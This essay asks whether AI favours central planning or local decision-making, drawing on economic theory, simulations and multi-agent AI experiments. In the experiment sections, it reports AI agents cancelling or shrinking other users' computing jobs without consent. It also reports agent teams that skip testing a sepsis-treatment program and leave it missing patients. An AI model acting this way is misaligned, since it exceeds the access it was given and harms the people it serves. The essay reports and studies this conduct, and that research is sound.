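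AI can find things that nobody knew. APG's *AI and the upside-down world* (2026), a reply to Sandbu from a Dutch pension investor, acknowledges that AI is solving mathematical problems that stumped researchers for decades. Pirrong's claim that AI cannot get beyond its training data is therefore too strong, especially since a system in use can also read new data as they arrive. But a computer can check a proof by itself, while testing a new product requires customers. As APG points out, consumers were not clamoring for an iPhone in 2006, and the extent of demand became clear only after Apple had made one.

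The Cosmos essay tells a similar story about the Walkman. Sony's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. Akio Morita, the company's co-founder, launched it anyway in 1979, though the rest of the firm objected. The essay argues that people wanted a Walkman partly because it existed, so no earlier data could have contained the preference.

These stories support competition between firms more than local discretion within one, since at Sony a man at the top overruled everyone else. A headquarters with good AI may also run small trials better than independent shops can. A chain of 1,000 cafés can try a new soup at 50 of them on Monday and compare their sales with the rest by Friday, while the owner of a single café may struggle to tell whether a soup sold well because of the recipe or because the week was cold.

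Large bets are harder to test this way, and they benefit from having many independent judges. Suppose a good but odd idea has a 10 percent chance of convincing any one funder. A single planner would back it one time in ten. With 20 funders who judge independently, the chance that at least one backs it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. The 20 funders will also back more bad ideas, so having many funders is worthwhile only if the gains from the successes exceed the losses from the failures.

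If all 20 funders follow the same AI model's recommendations, the chance falls back to 10 percent. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) found it "all too easy" to imagine a large share of humanity getting its information from one model. A better model would identify more of the good ideas. A planner could also reserve money for long shots, but it would have to keep funding ideas that its own best model rated poorly.

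#### Do markets really make these bets?

Jayadev and Mason (2026), in *Green Energy, AI and Planning*, reply that a small group already makes the largest investment decisions. They cite a forecast that four companies will spend over $1.5 trillion on data centers in a year, a quarter of all US fixed investment. In their view, neither this boom nor China's expansion of solar manufacturing responds to market demand, because investors accept years of losses for a future they believe in. They write that "to organize money is to select some futures and foreclose others" and conclude that finance is planning. They also suggest that decisions may be more centralized in the American AI boom than in Chinese solar, where local governments compete.

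This is a good answer to the claim that current prices alone direct investment. It doesn't show that one planner would do as well as several competing investors, because a founder turned down by one investor can still ask another.

Pirrong also argues that Sandbu's planner would destroy its own data source. Sandbu wants AI to learn about preferences and technology from the prices in vast numbers of transactions, but if AI allocates the resources, those transactions never happen. The objection is strong against a planner that replaces every market. It is weaker against Lange's scheme, which keeps markets for consumer goods but not for capital goods. It hardly applies to a café chain, which can look up the price of an oven no matter how tightly headquarters controls the branches.

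#### AI changes how much there is to know

AI may gather existing knowledge but also reduce the supply of new knowledge. Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) explains that people usually learn general lessons while working on their own problems, which adds to the knowledge others can use. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model what happens when people put less effort into learning because AI agents give them good personal recommendations. In the model, if effort drops sharply enough and the recommendations are accurate enough, general knowledge eventually vanishes, even though everyone still gets high-quality personal advice. Welfare is highest when the recommendations have an intermediate level of accuracy.

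This effect is theoretically possible but has not been measured. In the same model, better pooling of what people learn always raises welfare. A headquarters could therefore help by sharing lessons among its branches, as long as the branches still had a reason to learn.

AI also adds to the activity that a center has to follow. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention a "red queen" scenario, in which everyone must run to stay in place because machines multiply the contingencies that other machines must account for. For example, every café, supplier and regular customer might have a software agent that renegotiates orders by the hour. Ten times as many agents would make about a hundred times as many possible pairs. The amount to be known could therefore grow along with the ability to track it, though most pairs would never deal with each other and headquarters might need only summaries. Better AI can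 propose more trials and learn from them faster, but somebody still has to run them.

### What people hide from a center

A manager may have good reason to withhold information that headquarters wants. Gogoll separates this problem of motives from the problem of knowledge that nobody can put into words. Pirrong points out that firms design accounting systems and pay schemes partly to draw out what their employees know, and asks why AI would make this easy when firms find it so hard.

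A hypothetical dairy can bottle 100 crates of milk an hour, but its planners know only that such dairies can bottle between 80 and 100. The manager gets a yearly bonus worth 10 for meeting the target. Bottling 80 takes no special effort, but each crate above 80 brings overtime disputes and other trouble that offset 0.5 of the bonus's value to the manager. If the manager admits to 100, the planners set the target at 100, and the trouble of 20 extra crates cancels the bonus. If the manager claims that 80 is the limit, the manager gets the bonus without the extra trouble, and the planners lose 20 crates an hour.

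The planners might try paying 0.8 for each crate above the target. This works over a single year. The manager still claims 80 but bottles 100, and ends up with 10 + 16 − 10 = 16. But suppose the manager stays for two years and the planners set the second target equal to the first year's output.

| Manager's choice and planners' rule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottles 100 at once, and the target rises to 100 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
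| Holds back to 80 in year 1, then bottles 100 | 10 | 16 | 26 |
| Bottles 100 in both years, with the target fixed at 80 | 16 | 16 | 32 |

The manager does better by holding back in the first year, a problem economists call the ratchet effect. A promise to leave the target at 80 would solve it, but once planners have seen that the dairy can bottle 100 crates, they will be tempted to break the promise.

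AI can help by monitoring. Electricity meters, cameras and comparisons with similar dairies might reveal that 100 was possible. In the single year without extra pay, if the system exposes a false claim with probability *p* and the fine is *F*, a false claim is worth 10(1 − *p*) − *pF* on average. Honesty is worth nothing, so the dairy gains by lying as long as *p* is below 10/(10 + *F*). To remove that gain, the system must catch at least half of all false claims if the fine is 10, and all of them if there is no fine. If the system wrongly flags a dairy that really can manage only 80, the dairy may get a fine and a target it cannot meet.

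Managers will adapt to the monitoring. A manager who knows that the planners read the meters can run the line slowly all year, and the meters will record its speed accurately without showing that it could run faster. AI may also make the ratchet worse, since a center that infers more from this year's output gives the manager more reason to keep it low. If the planners automate the manager's job, that conflict may disappear, but the dairy's suppliers and customers will still have information to hide.

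Electricity markets show that a central operator can coordinate production using reports from self-interested companies. Pirrong describes how regional grid operators in the United States collect offers from generators and bids from buyers, by location and for periods as short as five minutes. The operators then use an optimization program to choose which plants run. Pirrong considers this close to Lange and Lerner's market socialism, but the operators rely on information from companies with their own money at stake. Generators may still ask for more than their costs when they expect the operator to need their power.

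People sometimes report too much rather than too little. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi give an example in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that compares large language models to markets and bureaucracies. In Maoist China, they write, provincial statistics overstated the harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. Satellite images and crop models might expose such exaggeration today.

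But Farrell and Shalizi see reasons to suspect that AI will make officials even less aware of what is going wrong. Developers of Chinese models train them to avoid direct answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre, and officials who relied on models with similar gaps might miss real problems. Bureaucrats with their own agendas could also word their prompts to get the answers they wanted. Better AI reduces misreporting where a sensor can replace a report, but it can increase misreporting where people expect the center to use whatever it learns against them.

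### Whose aims should the center serve?

Even planners who knew everything about the nation's milk would need a rule for weighing one household's gains against another's. Suppose they must decide whether the next tanker goes to schools or to a cheese factory. If 60 households would each gain 1 unit from more school milk and 40 would each gain 2 units from cheaper cheese, the school milk would win a majority vote by 60 to 40, but the cheese would produce the larger total gain, 80 units to 60.

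Hayek said in the 1968 lecture that an organization serves a "uniform hierarchy of ends", whereas people use a market for many different and even opposed purposes. He acknowledged that a market therefore doesn't ensure that the needs most people consider important are met first. Markets also give more influence to people with more money. Choosing which goals to serve is easier within a café chain, because the owners can tell headquarters to maximize profit, although the staff may want other things. A planner for a whole country has no comparable instruction that everyone accepts.

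Some socialists want public bodies to weigh values. Aaron Benanav, for instance, proposes Investment Boards that would apply values other than efficiency to production. The Ideas Letter's *The Socialist Charcuterie Board* objects that people also discover values while producing things, and that Benanav's firms can only choose among values already available to them. If that is right, a central planner can't set its aims once and leave the rest to calculation.

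Even the categories in the data can favor one side. Farrell and Shalizi describe how grain grades in nineteenth-century Chicago let buyers trade without inspecting every load. Grain elevator owners mixed just enough good grain into poorer grain for the blend to earn a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how such a technical-looking system worked against them. Farrell and Shalizi expect similar disputes over AI, whose categories may be even harder to describe in ordinary language. They also argue that public agencies face demands that can't be measured on a common scale, so there is no optimal design for an AI to find.

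Acemoglu cites the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. In his account, Stalin had enough information and used it to extract as much grain as possible. Accurate harvest figures might have saved lives in Mao's China, but in Ukraine better information could have made the extraction more thorough. Better AI therefore doesn't determine a central planner's aims, but the choice of aims matters more because AI makes the planner more effective at pursuing them.

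Acemoglu applies a milder version of this concern to private companies. In 2023, he named Alphabet and Microsoft as companies whose business is centralizing information, and argued that the drawbacks of centralization depend on who is ultimately in control. He concluded that decentralization was still desirable but might now require regulation to preserve it, which Hayek's admirers have usually opposed.

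## Does one planner beat many decision-makers in simulations and experiments?

Even with accurate local data and aims that everyone accepted, a central planner would still have to work out a plan. Mathematicians have known for decades how to state this problem, and the dispute has been over whether anyone could solve it for a whole country. More recently, researchers have used simulations and teams of AI agents to compare one planner with many separate decision-makers.

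### Adding up what a plan needs

The economist Wassily Leontief described an economy as a set of sectors that use each other's products. Let *d* be final demand, the amount of each product that households and other end users want, and let *x* be total output. The table *A* lists the recipes, so each entry is the amount of one product that goes into a unit of another. Total output has to cover both the inputs and the final demand:

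*x* = *Ax* + *d*.

Imagine an economy that makes only coal and electricity. Mining a unit of coal takes 0.2 units of electricity, and generating a unit of electricity takes 0.5 units of coal. Households want 10 units of coal and 160 of electricity. If total outputs are *c* and *e*, then

*c* = 0.5*e* + 10 and *e* = 0.2*c* + 160.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives *c* = 0.1*c* + 90, so *c* = 100 and *e* = 180. The mines have to produce ten times as much coal as households burn, because the power stations need the other 90 units.

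A planner can reach the same answer by adding up the inputs in rounds instead of solving the equations directly. Producing the households' order takes 80 units of coal and 2 of electricity. Producing those inputs takes another 1 unit of coal and 16 of electricity, which in turn take 8 units of coal and 0.2 of electricity. The additions soon become tiny, and the totals, including the order itself, settle at 100 units of coal and 180 of electricity. This works because producing a unit of coal indirectly uses up only 0.1 units of coal. If it used up more than a whole unit, no amount of mining could supply the households.

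### Choosing the best plan

Leontief's equation takes the targets as given and allows one recipe per product. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich worked on the harder problem of choosing what to make and how. His method, linear programming, finds the plan with the highest total value when that value and the resources used are both weighted sums of the amounts made with each recipe.

For example, a bakery has 100 oven hours and 110 kilograms of flour. A batch of bread takes 1 oven hour and 2 kilograms of flour, and a batch of cakes takes 2 hours and 1 kilogram. The planner values bread at 4 a batch and cakes at 5. The best plan is to make 40 batches of bread and 30 of cakes, which uses all the oven time and flour and has a total value of 310.

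The calculation also gives each resource a shadow price, the amount by which one more unit of it would raise the total. Here it is 2 for an oven hour and 1 for a kilogram of flour. At these prices, the resources used cost 2 + 2 = 4 for bread and 4 + 1 = 5 for cakes, which is what each product is worth. The planner can also use the prices to judge a new product. A pie that needs one hour and one kilogram costs 3, so it is worth baking only if its value is above 3.

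Mises had argued that planners could not compare such uses without a market for capital goods. Shadow prices partly answer this objection because they can be calculated without trade. But they depend on the values the planner assigns. If the planner valued cakes at 9 instead of 5, the best plan would be 50 batches of cakes and no bread, and the shadow price of flour would fall to zero because some flour would be left over.

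### How large is the calculation?

The statistician Cosma Shalizi argued that a whole economy was far too big for this method in a 2012 essay, *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*. For *n* variables, *m* constraints and a tolerated error ε, the best guarantee he had for the number of arithmetic steps was proportional to

(*m* + *n*)^(3/2) *n*² log(1/ε).

When the number of constraints grows along with the number of variables, *n*, the time needed to solve the problem grows like *n*^3.5. A problem a thousand times larger therefore takes about 30 billion times as long.

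Shalizi started from an estimate that the Soviet Union had 12 million distinct products in 1983. In 2012, commercial software on a desktop computer could solve a problem with about that many variables in a few minutes, and he generously assumed it would take one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so a plan has to count the same product in different places as different goods. With 1,000 locations, there are 12 billion variables, and computing one plan would take about a thousand years. Accepting a rougher plan saves little time, because computing time depends only logarithmically on the allowed error. Computing only the prices, as some Soviet reformers hoped to do, is as hard as computing the whole plan.

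Fixed costs make the problem even harder. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs fuel and a crew even if it is nearly empty, so a planner can't assume that a half-full flight costs half as much as a full one. Linear programming doesn't cover such cases, and no general method solves them quickly. Shalizi pointed out that fixed costs also undermine the textbook proofs that markets are efficient.

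The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell had already argued that planning was feasible, mainly because most products go directly into only a few others. Yogurt isn't used to make steel, to take an example from P2P Foundation's *Labour Algorithms*, which also quotes Cockshott's complaint that the critics assumed "pathologically inefficient" methods. In *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, Cockshott described an algorithm for a balanced plan whose running time grows only slightly faster than the number of products. He and Cottrell estimated that a mid-1980s supercomputer would have needed over a million years to solve Leontief's equations for 10 million products by the standard method. They estimated it would need only about 17 minutes if it skipped the empty entries in the table of inputs and added up inputs round by round,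 as in the coal example.

Shalizi replied in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012) that this was the easy part. Once somebody has decided on 40 batches of bread and 30 of cakes, adding up the flour is simple, but a planner has to compare many such combinations and many ways of making each product. He called it "preposterously optimistic" to treat the adding up as the main difficulty. According to a reader's comment under Shalizi's first essay, Cockshott and Cottrell's scheme gets its targets partly from markets for consumer goods. Their planners would still need some way to choose between production methods.

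The same reader mentioned a linear program with a billion variables that 1,280 processors had solved in 50 minutes. Shalizi answered that the method relied on already knowing how to split the problem into nearly separate parts, which nobody knows how to do for an economy. His own estimate of a thousand years is also uncertain, because it comes from an upper bound for the hardest problems of a given size, and real economies may be easier.

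Planning a firm is easier than planning an economy. If a chain of 1,000 cafés orders 200 ingredients for each day of the week, its plan has 1.4 million variables, fewer than a desktop could handle in 2012. Shalizi accepted that planning works where the data are good, the aim is clear and the scope is limited, and he expected the feasible scope to grow with computing power.

#### What better algorithms leave out

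The guarantee Shalizi used depends on how precise the answer has to be. A strongly polynomial algorithm has a stronger guarantee. Its number of arithmetic steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of variables and constraints, however many digits the data have.

Such a guarantee doesn't necessarily make a national plan quicker to compute. An algorithm whose running time grows like *n*^10 can be strongly polynomial, and for large problems it would be slower than the one Shalizi considered.

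A better algorithm also doesn't supply the numbers. In the bakery, somebody has to measure how much oven time a cake takes, count the flour and decide that cakes are worth 5. Across an economy, the knowledge problem makes the first two tasks difficult, and the third requires choosing aims. Solving the problem faster helps most when a planner already has this information and needs to update the plan often.

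### A simulated contest between a planner and two markets

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares a planner with two kinds of market in the same simulated economy, which has 150 sectors, 140 firms and ten regions. The planner's demand figures are off by about 3 percent on average. It uses Leontief's equation to set output and gives priority to essential goods. In the ordinary market, firms respond to expected profit margins and prices move with shortages over ten rounds. The second market, called the "meta-market", has smoother prices and a larger reserve supply.

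The model scores each system by its loss, a weighted sum of eleven harms that include unmet demand, inequality, corruption and administrative cost. Across ten simulated worlds, the planner's mean loss was 0.1018, compared with 0.3072 for the ordinary market and 0.2679 for the meta-market. The planner also won in five more worlds under every set of weights tried. A search for conditions that would make the planner lose found none, though it came close to losing when capacity was scarce. The planner also won in all 100 worlds that Fernández Salguero generated afterwards.

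Fernández Salguero nevertheless denies that this shows planning is better. The largest problem is that only the planner uses the production table *A*. The firms in the two markets don't buy inputs from each other. They therefore avoid shortages of parts, but they also can't pass orders up the supply chain, which is one of the main things real markets do.

Many sectors also have no firm. The program assigns each firm to a sector at random, so the expected number of empty sectors is 150 × (149/150)^140, or about 59. The representative world had 61, or 40.7 percent of all sectors. In a real economy, an unserved market would attract new firms, but here none can enter. The planner, however, sets a production target for every sector without having to build a factory first. Running more worlds can't correct this, because each new world also has empty sectors that firms can't enter.

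The scoring favors the planner too. The program sets the planner's rights violations to zero, whatever the planner does. It also compares total output with final demand. In the coal example, that would count all 100 units as available to households, even though the power stations need 90 of them. The planner has a rule that raises essential supply toward 94 percent of demand, while the markets have no rationing or emergency purchasing. In a simulated fuel crisis, unmet essential demand was 8 percent under the planner and 78 percent in the ordinary market. The supply rule could explain that gap, and a government could add the same rule to a market economy.

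The benchmark is more useful as a list of what a fair test needs. Planners and markets should face the same production recipes and the same costs of building capacity, and firms should be able to enter empty sectors. Fernández Salguero also proposes testing planners and markets with the same reserves and priority rules, in different combinations. That would show how much of a system's success comes from the reserves and rules, and how much from who decides.

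### One AI agent or one for each person?

Experiments with AI agents avoid some of these problems because the same model can play both the single planner and the separate decision-makers. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one coordinator that served every user with teams in which each user had their own agent. The experiments used five models and 77 scenarios in which users wanted more than a shared resource could provide.

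In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers wanted to run jobs overnight on a shared computing budget. In another, four programmers wanted their code fixed and merged before a deadline. In a third, a fully booked clinic could fit in an urgent patient only by moving a routine appointment. The table gives results for two Anthropic models as a percentage of the best achievable result.

| Setting and model | One coordinator | Team whose agents can send messages | Team after the best fix |
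|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, Opus 5 | 64 | 30 | Above the coordinator with 4 or 8 users |
| Computing budget, Sonnet 5 | 32 | 12 | Above the coordinator with 4 or 8 users |
| Code deadline, Opus 5 | 92 | 81 | 97 |
| Code deadline, Sonnet 5 | 93 | 78 | 97 |
| Clinic, Opus 5 | 84 | 71 | 95 |
| Clinic, Sonnet 5 | 74 | 65 | 92 |

The coordinator did better than the teams in every original comparison in the table. Without messages, teams sharing the computing budget did even worse, at 7 percent for Opus 5 and 2 percent for Sonnet 5. In a fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator honored one user's special request about twice as often as the teams.

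The reasons varied. With the computing budget, many agents never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. At the code deadline, the teams didn't put the most valuable work first. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents often failed to book the patient even when they had the facts. When the facts about a patient's urgency arrived over several calls, the agent in charge knew all of them in 57 percent of the cases Opus 5 missed.

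More conversation didn't always help. In one clinic comparison, Opus 5 teams that couldn't send messages succeeded 81 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for teams that could. The agents that couldn't send messages could still read shared patient notes and the calendar. For some tasks, a shared record may coordinate people better than direct discussion, much as Hayek thought prices could.

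Some fixes added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In the computing-budget case, a lead improved the results whether it controlled the jobs or only gave advice. In the code-deadline case, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead as with one when they were told the release manager's priorities. Sonnet 5 agents did too, once they were also told that the last item should be dropped. In the clinic case, the fix was to give every agent a set of instructions, such as not to send urgent patients elsewhere.

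So a team can sometimes match a central decision-maker if it gets a common ranking or rule. This resembles Lange's scheme, in which the board sets prices and plant managers decide the rest. But the original coordinators in the table didn't get the extra help that the repaired teams did, and might have improved with it too. The results therefore don't show whether a repaired team is better than an equally well-instructed coordinator.

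#### When do teams do better?

In a survey of other recent work, Paliskara and colleagues report that in simulated consulting and software firms, teams of agents were more effective than individual agents but less aligned with ethical goals (Shen and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI also used many agents working together to obtain its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. But Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 260 configurations and found that coordination lowered accuracy on tasks whose steps had to be done in order. Xu and colleagues (2026) found that a single agent often matched a team of copies of the same model.

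These findings are consistent if the benefit of a team depends on how well the work can be divided. Many agents can explore different approaches to a proof at once, and only one needs to succeed. When agents work in sequence, each builds on what the last one passed on, so mistakes and omissions accumulate. Copies of one model may also add little because they tend to produce the same ideas.

#### Who notices what falls between the jobs?

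Dividing work among agents can change the outcome even when they all have the same goal. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single coder agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, using five Anthropic models. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

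The agents were instructed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. They couldn't do both, so they had to choose between missing cases and overspending. The test group had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, so catching 95 percent meant treating at least 27 people. At $4,000 for each of them and $500 for each of the other 73, the average cost would be $1,445.

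The teams missed more patients than the single agent did. The share of cases they caught was about 59 percentage points lower with Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, 36 points lower with Opus 4.7, and only about 1 point lower with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Greater capability therefore doesn't reliably make a team behave like a single agent. Missing more patients also kept costs down, so the teams weren't simply worse at the work.

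Srinivasan and colleagues trace most of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix it once they noticed. Differences in these three behaviors account for 84 percent of the gap across models. A group chat helped only some models, and having the agents review each other's code didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to give the team a written safety document and make one of the eight coders a safety lead who could change any file.

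### What can these tests show about an economy?

The agent experiments most closely resemble decisions inside a firm or a club that shares a budget. They provide little evidence about market concentration, because no agent has to win customers from a rival. They provide even less evidence about planning a whole economy. The coordinator can read every user's request in one place, so it avoids much of the problem of gathering scattered knowledge. The largest clinic teams had 52 agents, and the scenarios leave out most of the misreporting and communication delay that a national planner would face.

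Simulations and experiments are good at isolating causes because researchers can keep the model and the task the same while changing who sees the information or who has the power to act. If a team improves as soon as it gets a common ranking, poor coordination was probably holding it back, and a firm might fix that without moving every decision to headquarters. If a coordinator still does better after the team gets equally good information and rules, the case for centralization is stronger.

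#### Why AI agents may need residual control rights

Instructions to AI agents, like the contracts Grossman and Hart studied, can't cover every decision. In the sepsis experiment, the manager gave each coder a separate part of the program, and many agents kept to their own part even when the finished program would harm patients. The safety lead's power over every file worked much like a residual control right, because it covered problems that the other instructions hadn't assigned to anyone.

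Who held the power also mattered. Telling all eight coders that each was responsible for safety and should fix any problem they saw didn't close the gap on the sepsis task. Requiring them to refer problems to the manager, who could read the files but not edit them, didn't close it either. The successful lead could both examine the program and change it, which fits Jensen and Meckling's rule that the right to decide should go with the relevant knowledge.

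When agents work for different people, the situation is closer to Grossman and Hart's original problem. In the computing-budget experiment, GPT and Qwen agents canceled or shrank other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run on average, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such takeovers usually scored higher overall, but a researcher whose job was canceled might not consider the result better. Someone who expects others to cancel a half-finished job also has less reason to spend effort preparing it, just as a printer invests less when a publisher can take most of the gain.

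More capable agents could write longer contracts and renegotiate them faster. But they would also do more things that other agents didn't anticipate in their contracts, and a platform can't always verify whose job is more urgent. Copies of one model with one owner may avoid disputes over profit, but they still need a way to settle which copy decides when their instructions don't cover a situation.

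The right need not go to a central agent. A computing platform could give each researcher a share of the budget that no one else may use, and let the researchers' agents trade. A researcher with an urgent deadline could then buy computing time from one who can wait, and the price would replace some of the ranking that the team lead did in the experiment.

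## Could AI strengthen local decision-makers instead?

Local discretion is useful only to people who know enough to use it. Researchers who trade shares of a computing budget, for example, must be able to judge what an hour of computing is worth to them. Technology can bring knowledge to local decision-makers as well as to the center. *The distinct effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on firm organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) compares two jobs that changed in opposite directions. A century ago, an ambassador in a distant country could decide matters of war and peace because it was hard to consult the government at home. Today's ambassadors take directions from ministers and rarely make major decisions. Nurses can now diagnose many complaints that once required a highly skilled physician.

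Local decision-makers can lose discretion when it becomes easier to consult their superiors, as the ambassador did. The nurse gained discretion because the knowledge needed to make decisions became easier to get. AI makes both easier, so its effect on local decisions depends partly on which becomes easier by a larger margin.

### Asking and knowing

In *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, Garicano (2000) treats a hierarchy as a way to save on learning. Workers learn to solve the most common problems and pass the harder or rarer ones up to specialists, who then don't spend time on routine cases.

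Suppose the manager of a chain café faces 100 problems a month. Fifty are gaps in the staff rota, 25 are late deliveries, 15 are complaints, eight are broken machines and two are questions about food-safety law. For each kind of problem, the chain can either train the manager, which costs 60 a month, or let the manager call an expert at headquarters, at 5 a call. Training is cheaper for any kind that comes up more than 12 times a month, since 12 calls cost 60. The manager therefore learns to handle rotas, deliveries and complaints, and calls an expert about the rest.

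| | Cost of a call | Monthly cost of learning one kind | Problems the manager decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | 60 | 90 of 100 |
| Calls get cheaper | 2 | 60 | 50 of 100 |
| Learning gets cheaper | 5 | 24 | 98 of 100 |
| Both get cheaper | 2 | 24 | 90 of 100 |

If learning gets cheaper, the manager starts handling broken machines alone, but if calls get cheaper, the manager keeps control of little beyond the rota. When both costs fall by 60 percent, the chain's monthly bill falls from 230 to 92, but the manager makes the same decisions as before. A technology can therefore save a firm a lot of money without changing who makes which decisions.

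Bloom and colleagues use a more general version. Rank problems from most to least common, and let *z* be the point in the ranking up to which workers learn. Let *f*(*z*) be how often the problem at that point occurs, *a* the cost of learning one more problem, *h* the expert's time per question, and *M* the cost of that time, including the expert's own training. The firm does best where

*a* = *hMf*(*z*),

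so that learning one more problem costs as much as the expert time it saves. If *h* falls, only more frequent problems are worth learning, and workers decide less. If *a* falls, rarer problems become worth learning too, and workers decide more.

When learning gets easier, one expert can also support more people. In the café example, each manager makes two calls a month instead of ten, so an expert can serve five times as many cafés. Quicker calls could raise or lower that number, because each question takes less time but managers ask more often.

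In the model, there are no conflicts of interest, and whoever knows the answer in effect makes the decision. Outside a firm, one person can know the answer while another decides. *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2005) shows that the same division of knowledge can arise through consulting and referral markets. An independent café owner who calls a lawyer about food safety relies on the lawyer's knowledge but still has the final say. Easier communication moves decision rights to the center only when the answer comes from someone who can give orders.

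### What older software did in factories

In a 2014 study in *Management Science*, Bloom and colleagues tested these predictions on about 950 manufacturing firms in the United States, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Portugal, Sweden and the United Kingdom. In 2006, interviewers telephoned plant managers and asked how much they could invest without approval from headquarters. They also asked who really decided on hiring a permanent shop-floor worker, introducing a product, and sales and marketing. The study averages the four answers into one score for the plant manager's autonomy. Workers counted as autonomous if they mostly set their own pace and divided up tasks themselves, which was true in about 8 percent of cases.

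Data on technology came from Harte-Hanks, which sold information about firms' hardware and software. Two of the technologies mainly make information easier to obtain. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software puts a firm's orders, stocks, staff records and finances into one system, and computer-assisted design and manufacturing (CAD/CAM) helps production workers solve technical problems. The third, an internal data network (intranet), mainly makes communication easier.

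The table compares firms that have a technology in all their plants with similar firms that have it in none. A dash means the study's main comparison did not include that combination of technology and outcome.

| Technology | Plant manager's autonomy, in standard deviations | Chance that workers are autonomous | People reporting to the plant manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERP | +0.19 | – | – |
| CAD/CAM | – | +10 percentage points | About +28% |
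| Intranet | −0.19 | −4 points, statistically unclear | About −2%, statistically unclear |

The effects run in the direction the theory predicts wherever it makes a definite prediction. They also count against two rival explanations, each of which predicts an effect that was not found. If these technologies mattered because they helped plants coordinate with each other, intranets should have given plant managers more autonomy. If the software mainly automated routine tasks, CAD/CAM should have left workers with less to decide.

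The study is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size. Firms that trust their plant managers may also be more willing to buy planning software, so Bloom and colleagues looked for a cause of adoption unrelated to trust. They used distance from Walldorf, the German town where the ERP vendor SAP is based, because firms further away were less likely to have the software. This gave an effect of 1.88, about ten times the original estimate, from only 165 observations. Distance was a weak predictor of adoption, with an *F* statistic of about 5 where economists often want at least 10. CAD/CAM was also rare in the sample.

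Headquarters apparently learned more from ERP, yet plant managers with ERP had more autonomy. This complicates Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument that better information at headquarters leads to central control. In a draft paper, Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2010) surveyed information-technology managers at 431 firms. About three quarters said that ERP was likely to give top management more and better information, while only about a third said it was likely to speed up directives to employees. But ERP could not run a plant, so headquarters still needed someone there who could act on the data.

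The draft also extends the model to three levels, where a change that lets some local decision-makers decide more can leave others deciding less. If learning gets easier for middle managers, they ask headquarters less often. But their help also becomes easier to provide, so the workers below them learn less and ask more. An AI system for café managers might let them rely less on headquarters but leave the baristas with less to decide.

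### Which kind of technology is AI?

A capable AI can help people both learn and communicate, even within the same minute. It can explain to the café manager how to repair the espresso machine, or it can describe the fault to headquarters and return an instruction.

AI can also replace the expert. Asking headquarters was difficult largely because it took a scarce specialist's time, but software can answer thousands of managers at once. If asking and learning both become nearly effortless, the ratio from the café example is no longer a clear guide. Control over the software then matters more. Managers gain knowledge from an assistant if they rent it, choose its instructions and can ignore its advice, but headquarters can use the same assistant to centralize their decisions by writing the instructions, reading their questions and requiring them to follow the answers.

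Even an assistant that only advises can shift power. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) uses the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls information and initiative. Suppose 40 bakeries could supply a café, but its ordering system shows the manager only three. The manager has the formal right to choose, but whoever designed the shortlist has already ruled out 37 bakeries. The manager would keep much more real authority if they could also search the other 37.

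#### How much does the local user need to know?

In a set of slides, Garicano (2025) lists early experiments in which AI helped less skilled people most. Management consultants with below-median performance, for instance, did 43 percent better with GPT-4. Garicano, Li and Wu argue that hierarchies based on skill stop making sense once someone three months into the job can match a seasoned professional. Headquarters would then have less reason to reserve decisions for experienced people. But the experiments measured how well people did assigned tasks, and a firm can raise its novices' performance without giving them more authority.

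AI errors can restore the need for a hierarchy. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) models an AI whose mistakes create work for the people who must check its answers and pass doubtful cases up. Suppose an assistant handles all 100 of the café's monthly problems and gets 95 right. If the manager can spot the five mistakes, only those need to go to headquarters. Otherwise, the manager must either accept five bad decisions or ask someone to check all 100. AI that is right more often, or that flags its uncertain answers, therefore does more for local discretion than AI that is merely cheap.

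Some knowledge also goes out of date faster than a firm can renew it. *The Headless Firm* (2026) predicts that AI will favor larger firms where knowledge is stable, as in logistics and manufacturing, because better monitoring helps managers control a large hierarchy. In medicine, law, compliance and software, it predicts that outside specialists will do better because they can spread the cost of constant retraining and testing over many clients. For example, if keeping a legal AI system current costs 12,000 a year, a firm that builds its own pays all of it, while a specialist with 50 clients can charge each one 240 to cover it. No measured effects support these predictions yet, and they concern the size of firms more than who makes decisions inside them. A small firm that buys its expertise can stay independent, but it may come to depend on the specialist.

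### Goldfarb's case for local owners

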